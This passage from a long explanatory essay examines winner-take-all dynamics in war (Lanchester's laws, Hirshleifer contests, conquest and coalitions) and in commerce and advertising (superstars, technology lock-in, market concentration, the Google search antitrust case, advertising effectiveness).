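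Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found a similar result for the Korean War campaign from Inchon to Seoul. A single square-law battle did not fit the data. Three successive square-law battles did, with new loss rates every six or seven days, but three periods with a constant number of casualties fitted just as well.

Christopher Lawrence directs the Dupuy Institute, an American research organisation that collects data on past battles. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), he concludes that no test on historical data has shown that Lanchester's laws apply to ground combat. He lists nine studies as independent, but seven concern the Ardennes, Kursk or both, and all nine use data that his institute developed, so they provide less independent evidence than nine separate studies would. In a broader comparison of force ratios with casualty ratios at 628 data points, the institute found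 mostly noise. The relationship looked much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, although Lanchester's reasoning implies that numbers should have mattered more once armies had modern guns.

MacKay expects the square law to fit the records poorly. The law assumes a constant, bloody mêlée in which everyone can shoot at everyone, and nobody keeps good daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe many small engagements at different times and places. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it also means the square law may be of little use for analysing campaigns that last for weeks.

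MacKay also describes a more general formula, in which αR^x − βB^x stays constant. The exponent x is 1 for the linear law and 2 for the square law. Hartley's estimates from a range of battles imply that x is 0.7, so numbers count for even less than in the linear law. With that exponent, 1,000 soldiers who fight 800 to the finish have 63 left. The best-fitting exponents vary enormously from battle to battle, so 0.7 is not reliable for predicting individual battles.

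### Numbers, skill and morale

Lanchester's laws concern casualties. The largest source of data for predicting who wins is HERO, a set of records on battles between 1600 and 1989, most of which lasted a day or less. Military historians recorded the size of each army where they could, and rated qualities such as leadership and morale.

Rotte and Schmidt used these records in 2002 to estimate how much each factor changes the attacker's chance of winning. Jia and Skaperdas report the results:

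| Change in the attacker's favour | Effect on its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Better leadership | +45 percentage points |
| Higher morale | +27 |
| Better intelligence | +26 |
| Better logistics | +20 |
| Surprise | +14 |
| One more attacker for each defender | +5 |

Better technology and training had no clear effect. The average attacker had 2.16 soldiers for each defender. If such attackers win between half and two-thirds of the time, the ratio formula with m a little below 0.5 gives a gain of about five percentage points from one more soldier per defender. By that estimate, numbers alone have a less than proportionate effect.

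This estimate may be too low. A commander who expects a hard fight brings more troops, and a well-led army can risk attacking with fewer. Both habits make numbers look less useful than they are. The historians also knew who had won when they rated each side, and may have credited winners with better leadership and morale than they had. Reiter and Stam argued in 1998 that this bias isn't severe, since few of the ratings are strongly related to victory.

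Other evidence suggests that numbers matter much more. Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, concluded from the Napoleonic wars that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. At two to one, the ratio formula gives the larger army an 80% chance of winning when m is 2 and a 94% chance when m is 4. But *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017), which cites Clausewitz on this point, reports finding no clear evidence on which formula describes war.

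The records don't settle the choice between the ratio and difference formulas either. Hwang found in 2009 that the ratio formula fits the battles of seventeenth-century Europe. The HERO data for the Second World War give only the ratio between the two forces, so they can't be used to test a formula based on the difference. Hirshleifer pointed to Trevor Dupuy's curves for combat between Allied and German forces, in which extra strength helps most when the sides are nearly equal, as the difference formula predicts.

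A possible reason for the disagreement is that the value of numbers depends on how an army fights. Biddle (2004) argues in *Military Power* that modern weapons destroy any army that exposes itself to them, so an army that has not learned to reduce its exposure, for example by dispersing and using cover, can't survive long enough for its numbers to matter. Superior numbers can therefore be decisive or nearly irrelevant. The Wagon Box Fight of 1867, which Johnson and MacKay (2015) discuss, is a small example. Crazy Horse's warriors had surprise and far greater numbers, but failed to overcome American soldiers who had cover and fast-loading rifles.

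If Biddle is right, a small advantage in effective strength may often decide a battle, even if battles look like lotteries to someone who can only count soldiers. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models this by treating each battle as an all-pay auction in effective effort, which combines a fighter's material strength with the effort he chooses to make. Everyone can see material strength, but a fighter's effort depends on how much he privately cares about winning. Since neither side knows how motivated its opponent is, neither knows who will win. Häfner shows that their chances of winning follow the ratio formula.

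### From battles to wars

Häfner treats the whole war as a tug-of-war. A side wins when its victories exceed its defeats by a certain number, however many battles this takes. His model predicts that the materially weaker side will fight more aggressively, and that wars will be shorter when the two sides are very unequal.

A tug-of-war is more decisive than the battles in it. In a simpler case than Häfner's, Red wins each battle with a probability of 60%, regardless of earlier results. If the war ends when one side is three victories ahead, Red's odds of winning it are (60/40)³, or 27 to 8, which is a 77% chance. This is the same as in a single contest at 60 against 40 with m = 3. In general, if each battle has decisiveness m and the war requires a lead of n victories, the decisiveness of the war is m × n. For example, battles with m = 0.5 make a war with m = 3 if victory requires a lead of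 six.

Stronger states should therefore win wars more reliably than larger armies win battles. Yet Biddle reports that the standard measures of military capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. This may be partly because these measures leave out skill, and partly because wars are a biased sample of disputes. A government that is sure to lose has good reason to give way before the fighting starts, so wars tend to happen when both sides think they have a chance. Strong states could therefore have a large advantage in disputes that never become wars, even if measured capability does not predict who wins the wars that are fought.

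### Peace and submission

Hirshleifer's difference formula can show when rivals will choose not to fight. In one of his examples, two sides each value a prize at 100, and the decisiveness parameter k is 0.04. If neither arms, each gets 50. The first unit of arms costs 1 and would raise a side's share by one percentage point, which is worth 1. Later units would add less, so neither side gains by arming.

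This peace is only just stable. Peace lasts if the prize is worth no more than 4/k, which is exactly 100 in the example. If the prize were worth 150, the first unit of arms would bring in 1.5 and both sides would want to arm. If k were 0.02, peace would last for any prize worth up to 200.

In the earlier example of submission, Red values the prize at 400 and Blue values it at 100. Blue has no reason to resist Red's 66 units of arms, because its first unit would cost 1 and bring in only 0.25. Matching Red's 66 units would win Blue half of the prize, worth 50 to it, but leave it 16 worse off than if it had bought no arms and won no share.

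If Blue valued the prize at 200, its best reply to Red's 66 would be to spend 110, which would leave it with 61 on average instead of the 13 it would get by submitting. Red's best reply would then be to spend 176, at which point Blue would do better to give up. Red could then go back to 66, and the cycle would start again.

Hirshleifer left such cases for later work. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that there is always exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms that Ewerhart calls peace, submission, insurgency and war. In insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force in place, while the weaker side sometimes does nothing and otherwise attacks with a larger force. In war, both sides are unpredictable. Better weapons often push rivals from peace towards conflict. Doubling the effectiveness of each unit of spending for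 both sides makes a prize of 100 as tempting as a prize of 200 was before.

### Why losers keep something

Few defeated states disappear, though the Confederate States of America did in 1865. The loser usually survives with less territory, reparations to pay or a government that the winner prefers. Finland, for example, gave up about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union in 1940 but remained independent.

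The cost of fighting gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose that Red has a 60% chance of winning a war for a prize of 100, and that the war would cost each side 10. On average, Red would gain 50 from fighting and Blue would gain 30, so both would do better with any settlement that gives Red between 50 and 70. If m is 1, Red's 60% chance of winning means that it has 60% of the arms, so a 60–40 settlement replaces an all-or-nothing war with a division in proportion to arms.

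Blue can keep something even if it is certain to lose a war. Red would gain 90 from fighting, so it would accept any offer above 90, and Blue could keep up to 10. If Blue could reduce Red's gain by another 20 by hiding supplies or fighting from the mountains during an occupation, it could keep up to 30. Refuges and the difficulty of collecting spoils, which Hirshleifer gave as reasons for using the difference formula, therefore improve the terms a loser can get. A winner with limited aims, such as taking one province, may also stop early because it has little reason to conquer the rest.

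James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war is destructive, both sides could always have done better by agreeing beforehand to the outcome the war would produce. Wars still happen, partly because governments disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose Red and Blue each expect war to do them damage worth 10% of what is in dispute. If Red thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want at least 70% of what is in dispute. If Blue thinks Red's chance is only 40%, Blue will want at least 50%, and no division can satisfy both. Battles can bring their beliefs closer together, which helps to explain why many wars end in a settlement before either side has lost its whole army.

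Ewerhart also mentions research on leaders. Critics of Fearon have objected that a leader may enjoy the benefits of a war while other people bear the losses. In the example with a 60% chance, if neither leader cared about those losses, 60–40 would be the only division that both would accept, and a small disagreement about the odds would rule out even that. A leader may also lose everything in a defeat that takes only one province from the country, so the winner's advantage (W) can be close to 1 for the person who decides whether to go on fighting.

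Settlements also fail when one side can't trust the other to keep to them. If Blue gives up a province, Red becomes stronger and may demand another. Dziubiński and colleagues describe Fearon's 1996 model, in which two states bargain over territory and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much of the territory it already holds. The larger state ends up with all the territory if its chance of winning is greater than its share, but the two states' shares even out if its chance is smaller.

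### Conquest

Fearon's dividing line matches the one in Hirshleifer's earlier work on anarchy. Dziubiński and colleagues extended the analysis to many kingdoms and to rulers who plan ahead. In their model, each kingdom has resources and borders some of the others. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler can stay at peace or attack one neighbour after another. The winner of each war takes the loser's whole kingdom and then borders the loser's other neighbours, and the losing ruler is eliminated.

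Suppose Red has 60 and Blue has 40, and they fight for the total of 100. If m is 2, Red wins 69% of the time, so it holds 69 on average after the war, a gain of 9. If m is 0.5, Red wins only 55% of the time, so it loses 5 on average and Blue gains 5. If m is 1, neither side gains or loses on average.

When m is above 1 and at least three rulers remain, every ruler, even the weakest, attacks as soon as it can. The wars continue until one ruler has conquered everyone it can reach, directly or through conquered territory. Weak rulers attack because waiting would be worse. With three equal kingdoms and m = 2, a ruler who attacks the other two in turn has a 50% chance of winning the first war and an 80% chance of winning the second, or 40% overall. If it waits until one of the other two has conquered the other, it faces a kingdom twice its size and has a 20% chance of winning.

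The largest kingdom is not always the most likely to survive. For example, three kingdoms in a row might have resources of 4, 5 and 8, with m so high that the larger side almost always wins. If chance picks the ruler with 8 to attack first, that ruler conquers everyone. If it picks the ruler with 5, that ruler takes the kingdom with 4 and can then beat the ruler with 8, by 9 to 8. If it picks the ruler with 4, that ruler attacks its only neighbour, the kingdom with 5, and loses, which again creates a kingdom of 9. The middle ruler therefore wins two times in three, despite starting with less than a third of the resources.

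Low decisiveness makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. When m is below 1, poorer rulers gain by attacking richer ones, but they do better to wait until their rivals have merged. If no ruler is very rich, all of them may stay at peace because they fear that one war would set off a war of all against all. But if one ruler is rich enough, that ruler's kingdom tempts the others to fight for it, and the wars again continue until a single ruler is left. In the computed examples, peace was more common when kingdoms had similar resources.

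These results depend on winners keeping everything they conquer. With Red at 60, Blue at 40 and m = 3, Red gains on average only if the war destroys less than 22% of their combined resources. When wars destroy resources, a poor kingdom can protect its larger neighbours from each other. In an example from the paper, where m is 16 and each war destroys 20%, kingdoms with 10 and 9 are separated by a much smaller one. If the small kingdom has less than about 1.8, a neighbour would lose more than it gained by conquering it, and neither goes through it to reach the other. If the two large kingdoms shared a border, the one with 10 would attack.

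### Coalitions against a conqueror

Dziubiński and colleagues also considered defensive alliances, in which weaker states pool their resources whenever an attacker threatens one of them. If any states can ally and m is high, a ruler needs more than half of all resources to conquer the rest, not just more than each rival has separately.

Geography can keep an alliance from forming. Suppose eleven kingdoms lie in a row. The middle one has 6 units of resources and each of the others has 1. The ten small kingdoms together have 10, which would be enough to stop it. But if allies need to be connected by land, the five kingdoms on one side can't join the five on the other, and each group has only 5 units. The middle kingdom can conquer one group and then the other, although it began with only 37.5% of the total.

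Napoleon benefited from a similar weakness in his enemies. He defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Russia again in 1807. In 1813, Austria, Prussia, Russia and Sweden fought him together at Leipzig and won. The square law gives a rough estimate of the benefit of coordination. An army of 1,000 that fights two equally good armies of 500 one after the other wins with 707 survivors, but if it fights both at once, they draw and nobody survives.

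Coalitions also contained Louis XIV of France and defeated Germany in both world wars. In China, however, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last to fall, had largely stayed out of the others' wars. An alliance protects all its members, but each would prefer the others to do the fighting, and a state far from the conqueror can easily conclude that the danger isn't urgent. The model leaves out this problem because its allies pool their resources automatically, whereas real allies have to be persuaded, often after the conqueror has grown.

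Europe and ancient China therefore had different outcomes even though strong states in both gained from conquest. High decisiveness gives a leading state a reason to keep expanding, but the state succeeds only if its rivals fail to act together while they still hold most of the resources. Members of a successful coalition have a further reason to leave the loser with something, because any member that took too much might become the next threat. After Napoleon's defeat in 1814, the allies let France keep roughly its 1792 borders.

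## Commerce: when one seller takes most of the market

A shop that is slightly better than its neighbour usually gets slightly more customers. Suppose two bakers, Red and Blue, charge the same price at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long, and a thousand customers live evenly along it. Each customer would pay £4 to avoid walking a kilometre. If the loaves are equally good, each baker gets half of the customers. If Red's loaf improves so that every customer values it at 40p more than Blue's, Red still gets only 55% of them, because most people near Blue don't think the better loaf is worth the extra walk.

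Differences in taste protect Blue in the same way, since someone who loves rye bread will put up with a lot from the only baker who makes it. Red's limited capacity also protects Blue, because Red can't sell 550 loaves if its oven only makes 520.

These protections can disappear. If a delivery service cut the cost of distance to 30p a kilometre, the same 40p improvement would win Red the whole street, provided it could bake a thousand loaves. Customers would be responding much more strongly to a small difference, which the ratio formula would represent as a higher m.

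### One performance for everyone

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. His explanation requires that customers find quantity a poor substitute for quality, as when people who want to hear a great singer won't settle for three mediocre ones. It also requires that performers can reach a large audience with little extra effort, as singers do through recordings.

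Suppose pupils value a lesson from Red at £11 and one from Blue at £10. If each teaches a class of 20 in person and there are plenty of pupils, Red earns £220 and Blue earns £200, so a teacher who is 10% better earns 10% more. Now suppose they sell recordings to 10,000 pupils, each of whom needs only one lesson, and copies cost nothing to make. Blue would cut its price almost to zero rather than sell nothing. Red can still charge just under £1 and sell to everyone, earning nearly £10,000 while Blue earns nothing.

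The economist Alfred Marshall, writing before broadcasting, expected singers' earnings to grow more slowly than those of business leaders because a human voice could reach only so many people. Recording removed that limit, but others remained. In Rosen's model, a performer's service gets worse or costs more to provide as the audience grows, so the market can support more than one star.

Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their success suggests. Adler disagrees in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), arguing that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can talk about it with others, so an artist who starts out slightly better known can become a star without being more talented. William Hamlen compared the record sales of more than a hundred singers with a measure of their voice quality and found that sales rose less than proportionately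 with quality. This counts against Rosen's view, although a good voice is only part of what makes a good record.

### When customers follow other customers

A product has a network effect when each user finds it more useful because other people use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A railway company gains more from a track width that many connecting railways also use. The side of the road that people drive on is a purer case, since the only advantage of either side is that other drivers have chosen it.

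In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modeled how such choices add up. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each customer picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it.

Suppose that customers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 5, while the others value B at 10 and A at 5. Each existing user of a technology adds 2 to its value for the next customer. Here is one possible run:

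| Customer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 6 and 2 |

The eighth customer would have chosen B if the two technologies had been equally popular, but A's lead of three users outweighs this preference. Everyone who arrives later will choose A too, and the lead will keep growing, which economists call lock-in.

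Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies the standard mathematics of such random walks to the version Arthur published in 1989. One technology is certain to get three users ahead eventually, after nine customers on average. Each starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first customer prefers A, A's chance rises to 67%, and if the second does too, it rises to 83%.

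Enthusiastic supporters also help a technology. If customers who prefer A valued it at 16 instead of 10, B would need a lead of six users to win them over, while A would need a lead of only three to win over B's supporters. A would then win two times in three, even though the two technologies have the same number of natural supporters.

The better technology can lose. Suppose all customers have the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while B is worth 5 and gains 3. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. If everyone had chosen B, each customer from the fourth onwards would have been better off; the tenth, for example, would have had a product worth 32 rather than 19.

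Arthur's results depend on returns that keep increasing. If each new user makes a technology less attractive, customers switch to whichever one is behind, and the two share the market. They can also share it if returns increase at first but then level off. While returns keep increasing at the same steady rate for both, the outcome in the model depends on how many users A leads by rather than its percentage lead. A lead of three users is enough for A to win in a market of ten or ten million, so Arthur's model has more in common with Hirshleifer's difference formula than with the ratio formula.

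Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines and typists learned the layout, which stayed in use long after the jamming problem had gone. Arthur mentions reports that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that this evidence was poor, partly because Dvorak had been involved in some of the tests. They also argued that a more careful trial in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can last, but weak evidence that it can last when a much better alternative exists.

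Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, calls the theory of lock-in and much of the evidence for it fundamentally flawed, because buyers and sellers have good reasons to coordinate on the better technology. Arthur's model leaves out much of this coordination. Nobody owns the technologies in it, so nobody can cut the price of one to attract early users. In the run above, an owner of B could have kept the eighth customer with a discount of just over 1. By the time A is ten users ahead, the same kind of customer would need a discount of more than 15, and a customer who prefers A would need more than 25. An owner with money and foresight can therefore prevent lock-in cheaply at the start, but a better technology without such an owner may lose.

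Governments have a similar difficulty if they want two such technologies to survive, as Arthur points out with the example of road and rail. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind does nothing, but a large one can drive the former leader out of the market.

### Luck in the Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small market several times. Nobody can rerun the history of the keyboard this way to see whether another layout would win. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

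A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads gave a measure of each song's quality. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, to see how the same songs would fare in eight separate runs.

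They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much easier to notice.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and they were more unequal in the second experiment than in the first. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them.

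Success also became harder to predict. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

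The evidence for the basic effect is strong, because chance alone decided who saw the download counts. The comparison between the two experiments is harder to interpret, because the second also put the popular songs at the top of the page, where they were easiest to click on, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues doubted that the change in participants mattered much. They also expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

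In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers showed some of 12,207 participants false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs gradually recovered. Luck therefore has the most influence when contestants are close in quality, which may be common among products that an editor or a record company has already selected.

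### Costs that fall with scale

A seller can also pull ahead because a larger business has lower costs per customer. Suppose a product costs £1,000,000 to develop and £1 a copy to supply. If Red has 60,000 customers and Blue has 40,000, Red's average cost is £17.67 and Blue's is £26. Red can charge £20, make a profit and take Blue's customers, which lowers Red's average cost further and raises Blue's.

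Arthur notes that Marshall had already tried to analyse several firms whose costs fall as they grow. Marshall could show that one of them would eventually take the whole industry, but not which one. The winner would be "whichever firm first gets a good start".

The advantage shrinks as the market grows. With 6 million customers against 4 million, Red's average cost is £1.17 and Blue's is £1.25, a difference that a slightly better product could make up for. A large market should therefore have room for more sellers. However, John Sutton observed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms in some industries respond to a larger market by spending more on research and advertising. If Red and Blue each spent £100,000,000 on development once the market was a hundred times larger, their average costs would again be £17.67 and £26.

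### How concentrated markets are

If these forces are getting stronger, the largest firms should be taking a growing share of sales. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017) argue in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* that this is happening in the United States. They find that sales have become more concentrated across much of the private sector, and they describe competition as increasingly "winner take most", with a few very profitable "superstar firms" gaining market share.

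Their fuller study, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), uses records on individual firms from the US government's five-yearly Economic Census. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' average share of their industry's sales rose from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing, and from about 15% to 30% in retailing. The study attributes this to globalisation or new technology pushing customers towards the most productive firms, much as cheap delivery pushed the street's customers towards the better baker.

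The answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure concentration. Many studies use Compustat, a database of companies listed on the stock market. It leaves out private companies and counts both domestic and foreign sales. The Federal Reserve (2023) compared concentration ratios from Compustat with those from the Economic Census, which also covers private companies but doesn't count imports. If three American carmakers sell every car made in the country, the census data show them with the whole market, even if half of buyers choose foreign cars.

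National concentration can also rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent grocer. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The largest firm's national share rises from 10% to 50%, but shoppers in each town now have two grocers instead of one. In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found this pattern in many American industries. But Smith and Ocampo, using census data, found that local concentration in retailing had risen too.

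The U.S. Census Bureau released the newest concentration figures, from its 2022 census, in April 2025. The American Action Forum reports in *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy* that average concentration ratios were largely unchanged between 2002 and 2022. The ranking of industries by concentration also changed little, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two years. Castiglia, Balbontin and Long (2025), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calculate that less than 5% of US industries are highly concentrated.

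Both organisations are think tanks that argue against stricter competition policy. Their figures may still be consistent with those of Autor and colleagues, whose data start twenty years earlier and end in 2012. Much of the rise may have happened before 2002, and an average can stay flat while a few large industries become much more concentrated. Even the higher figures describe markets far from winner-take-all, since four retailers with 30% of sales leave 70% to others.

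### Internet search

Search is one of the few large markets where a single firm has nearly all the business. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to the ruling, Google handled about 89% of general searches in the United States in 2020 and about 95% of those on mobile devices.

Mehta found that Google's scale helped it stay large. Search engines use clicks to identify useful results, and Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. The extra data improves its results, especially for unusual queries, and better results attract more users and advertising money. Google argued that additional data becomes less valuable as a company accumulates more, but Mehta concluded that scale still gave it an important advantage.

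Google also paid to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, spending $26.3 billion on this in 2021. About half of American searches were made through the browsers and phones these contracts covered. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Microsoft's Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches, though some people presumably use Edge because they like Microsoft's products. Google itself had estimated that it would lose 60–80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it lost the default position there.

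A browser sends searches to one default engine until the user changes the setting, so a rival that is almost as good as Google can't win a proportionate share of the default position on an iPhone. To win the position, it has to outbid Google, which earns more from each search and has more money to spend.

American law allows a firm to win a monopoly by having the better product. Mehta accepted that Google's search engine was the best, but he objected to its exclusive contracts. Google argues in its appeal that it won fairly and that there is no evidence its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts (MacRumors, 2026, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*).

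*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that gives each side some support. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points when the researchers made Google users choose a search engine. But a third of the people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks preferred to keep it afterwards, and many of those whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. This suggests that most users prefer Google when asked, though some do so because they have never tried anything else.

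Mehta's final order, issued in September 2025, banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's search and AI products and required Google to give competitors some of its search data, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, and he let it keep paying for default placement. Google must also supply search results to competitors. Sharing data is meant to reduce the quality advantage Google gets from having more users, but Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data would do little to raise Bing's market share.

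The order took effect on 3 February 2026. In May, MacRumors reported that Google had not yet had to share any data, because the committee in charge of the details had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies count as competitors. Google also wants the court to bar AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the data.

The government and most of the states that joined its case have also appealed. They want the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports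 that both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### What limits the winner

A network effect favours the leader most when customers can use only one product. Passengers want a taxi app with many drivers, and drivers want one with many passengers, so the larger app should keep growing. But if every driver has both apps open, both offer the same cars and waiting times, and the larger app loses its advantage. A large booking site likewise loses its advantage when hotels list their rooms on several sites. The leader in such a market therefore has a reason to demand exclusivity, or to offer bonuses to drivers who complete many trips in a week on its app alone.

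Differences between customers can keep a second seller in business even when the leader is cheaper or better on average. Arthur describes two machines for spinning cotton, the ring and the mule, that shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades. The mule could handle a wider range, so manufacturers chose according to the cotton they could get.

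Growth can also make a product worse or more expensive. Popular restaurants have queues, and popular websites attract spam. Hydroelectric power costs more as a country uses up its best sites for dams, which leaves part of the market to coal and nuclear power.

Regulators can weaken a network effect without breaking up the company that benefits from it. If telephone companies must connect each other's calls, a customer of the smallest one can reach as many people as a customer of the largest. The network is still valuable, but its value no longer depends on which company the customer pays. Rules that let people keep their phone numbers also make it easier to switch companies.

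New technology or a different way into the market can undo a lead that looks permanent. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of how a company that gets ahead can dominate, but Myspace was ahead first. News Corporation bought Myspace's parent company for $580 million in 2005, and by one count Myspace received about 80% of American visits to social networks in 2006. Facebook overtook it in the United States in 2009, and News Corporation sold Myspace in 2011 for about $35 million.

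Myspace's lead in total users protected it less than Arthur's model would suggest, partly because people mainly care whether their own friends use a network. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and spread from one university to the next, so it could be the largest network on a campus while still tiny nationally. Joining was also free, and students could keep their Myspace pages while they tried it. A market of many small groups can therefore switch to a new seller one group at a time, which would be much harder to do when changing the side of the road people drive on.

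### Paying to win

A company that wins an entire market may not make much money from it. If two equal companies compete for a monopoly worth 100 in an all-pay auction like the one described earlier, the higher bid averages 67 and the lower one 33. On average, the winner gains only 33 and the loser loses 33.

In many such races, firms bid by charging low prices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) discusses penetration pricing, which means selling cheaply at first to build a group of users who will attract others or find it hard to leave. Uber said in 2016 that it was losing more than $1 billion a year in China, where it and its rival Didi were subsidising rides. That August it sold its Chinese business to Didi for a minority stake.

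Money spent this way isn't all wasted, because much of it goes to passengers as cheap rides and to drivers as bonuses. But the winner has to recover what it spent by charging more later. If drivers and passengers can easily try a new app, higher fares will attract another rival, and the winner may have to choose between its profits and its market share.

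## Advertising: shares of attention, sales and votes

Economists have often modelled advertising as a proportionate contest, in which a brand that does 30% of the advertising gets 30% of the sales. Most measurements suggest that extra advertising raises a brand's sales by much less than this model predicts. Yet some heavily advertised markets have only a few large brands, one company dominates the software that sells advertisements on websites, and a few hundred extra votes can win a candidate an entire elected office.

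### The attraction model

In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), Lawrence Friedman asked how two companies should divide fixed advertising budgets among several areas if each company's share of an area's sales equals its share of the advertising there. He concluded that both should spend in proportion to each area's total sales. Suppose a city buys 800 units and a town buys 200, and two companies, Red and Blue, have budgets of 60 and 40. If both spend 80% of their budgets in the city and the rest in the town, Red sells 600 units. If Red alone moved a tenth of its budget from the city to the town, its sales would fall to about 593.

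Jia and Skaperdas note that Richard Schmalensee used a more general version in the 1970s. Each brand's attraction to customers depends on its advertising, price, quality and other factors. Its market share is its attraction divided by the total for all brands. If Red, Blue and Green have attractions of 50, 30 and 20, their market shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If Blue raises its attraction to 50, Red and Blue get 41.7% each and Green gets 16.7%.

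Bell, Keeney and Little (1975) showed in *A Market Share Theorem* that this formula follows from a few assumptions, including that a brand with no attraction sells nothing and that equally attractive brands have equal shares. The most restrictive assumption is that Red loses the same share whichever rival becomes more attractive by a given amount. With three or more brands, this rules out any exponent other than 1. If shares depended on the squares of the attractions, for example, Red would start with 65.8%. It would fall to 55.6% if Blue gained 10 units of attraction, but only to 58.1% if Green did.

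Real customers don't always behave this way. If Blue and Green both make cola and Red makes lemonade, a better advertisement for Blue will probably take more customers from Green than the formula predicts.

The theorem also concerns attraction rather than money. A brand that doubles its advertising budget may become only slightly more attractive. Its payoff is then proportionate to its attraction (m = 1) but grows much less than proportionately with its spending. Whether advertising is a proportionate contest therefore depends on how much extra spending raises sales.

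### What extra advertising gains

Researchers usually express the effect of advertising as an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 10% more advertising raises sales by about 1%. In the ratio formula, a brand's share s and its spending x are related by

s/(1 − s) = constant × x^m

if its rivals' spending stays the same. Differentiating this gives an elasticity of m(1 − s). A brand with 20% of a market of fixed size should therefore have an elasticity of 0.8 if the payoff is proportionate.

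*How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) combines the results of 56 studies. The average elasticity was 0.12 in the short term and 0.24 in the long term, which includes later purchases. Advertising worked better for durable goods than for things people buy every week, and better for new products than for established ones.

Even these averages may be too high, because companies advertise more when they expect to sell more, and researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) tried to avoid both problems in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. They estimated the effect of television advertising on 288 brands of consumer goods and reported all the results, whatever they showed. Among other methods, they compared neighbouring counties that see different advertisements because they are in different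 television markets. The median long-run elasticity was about 0.01.

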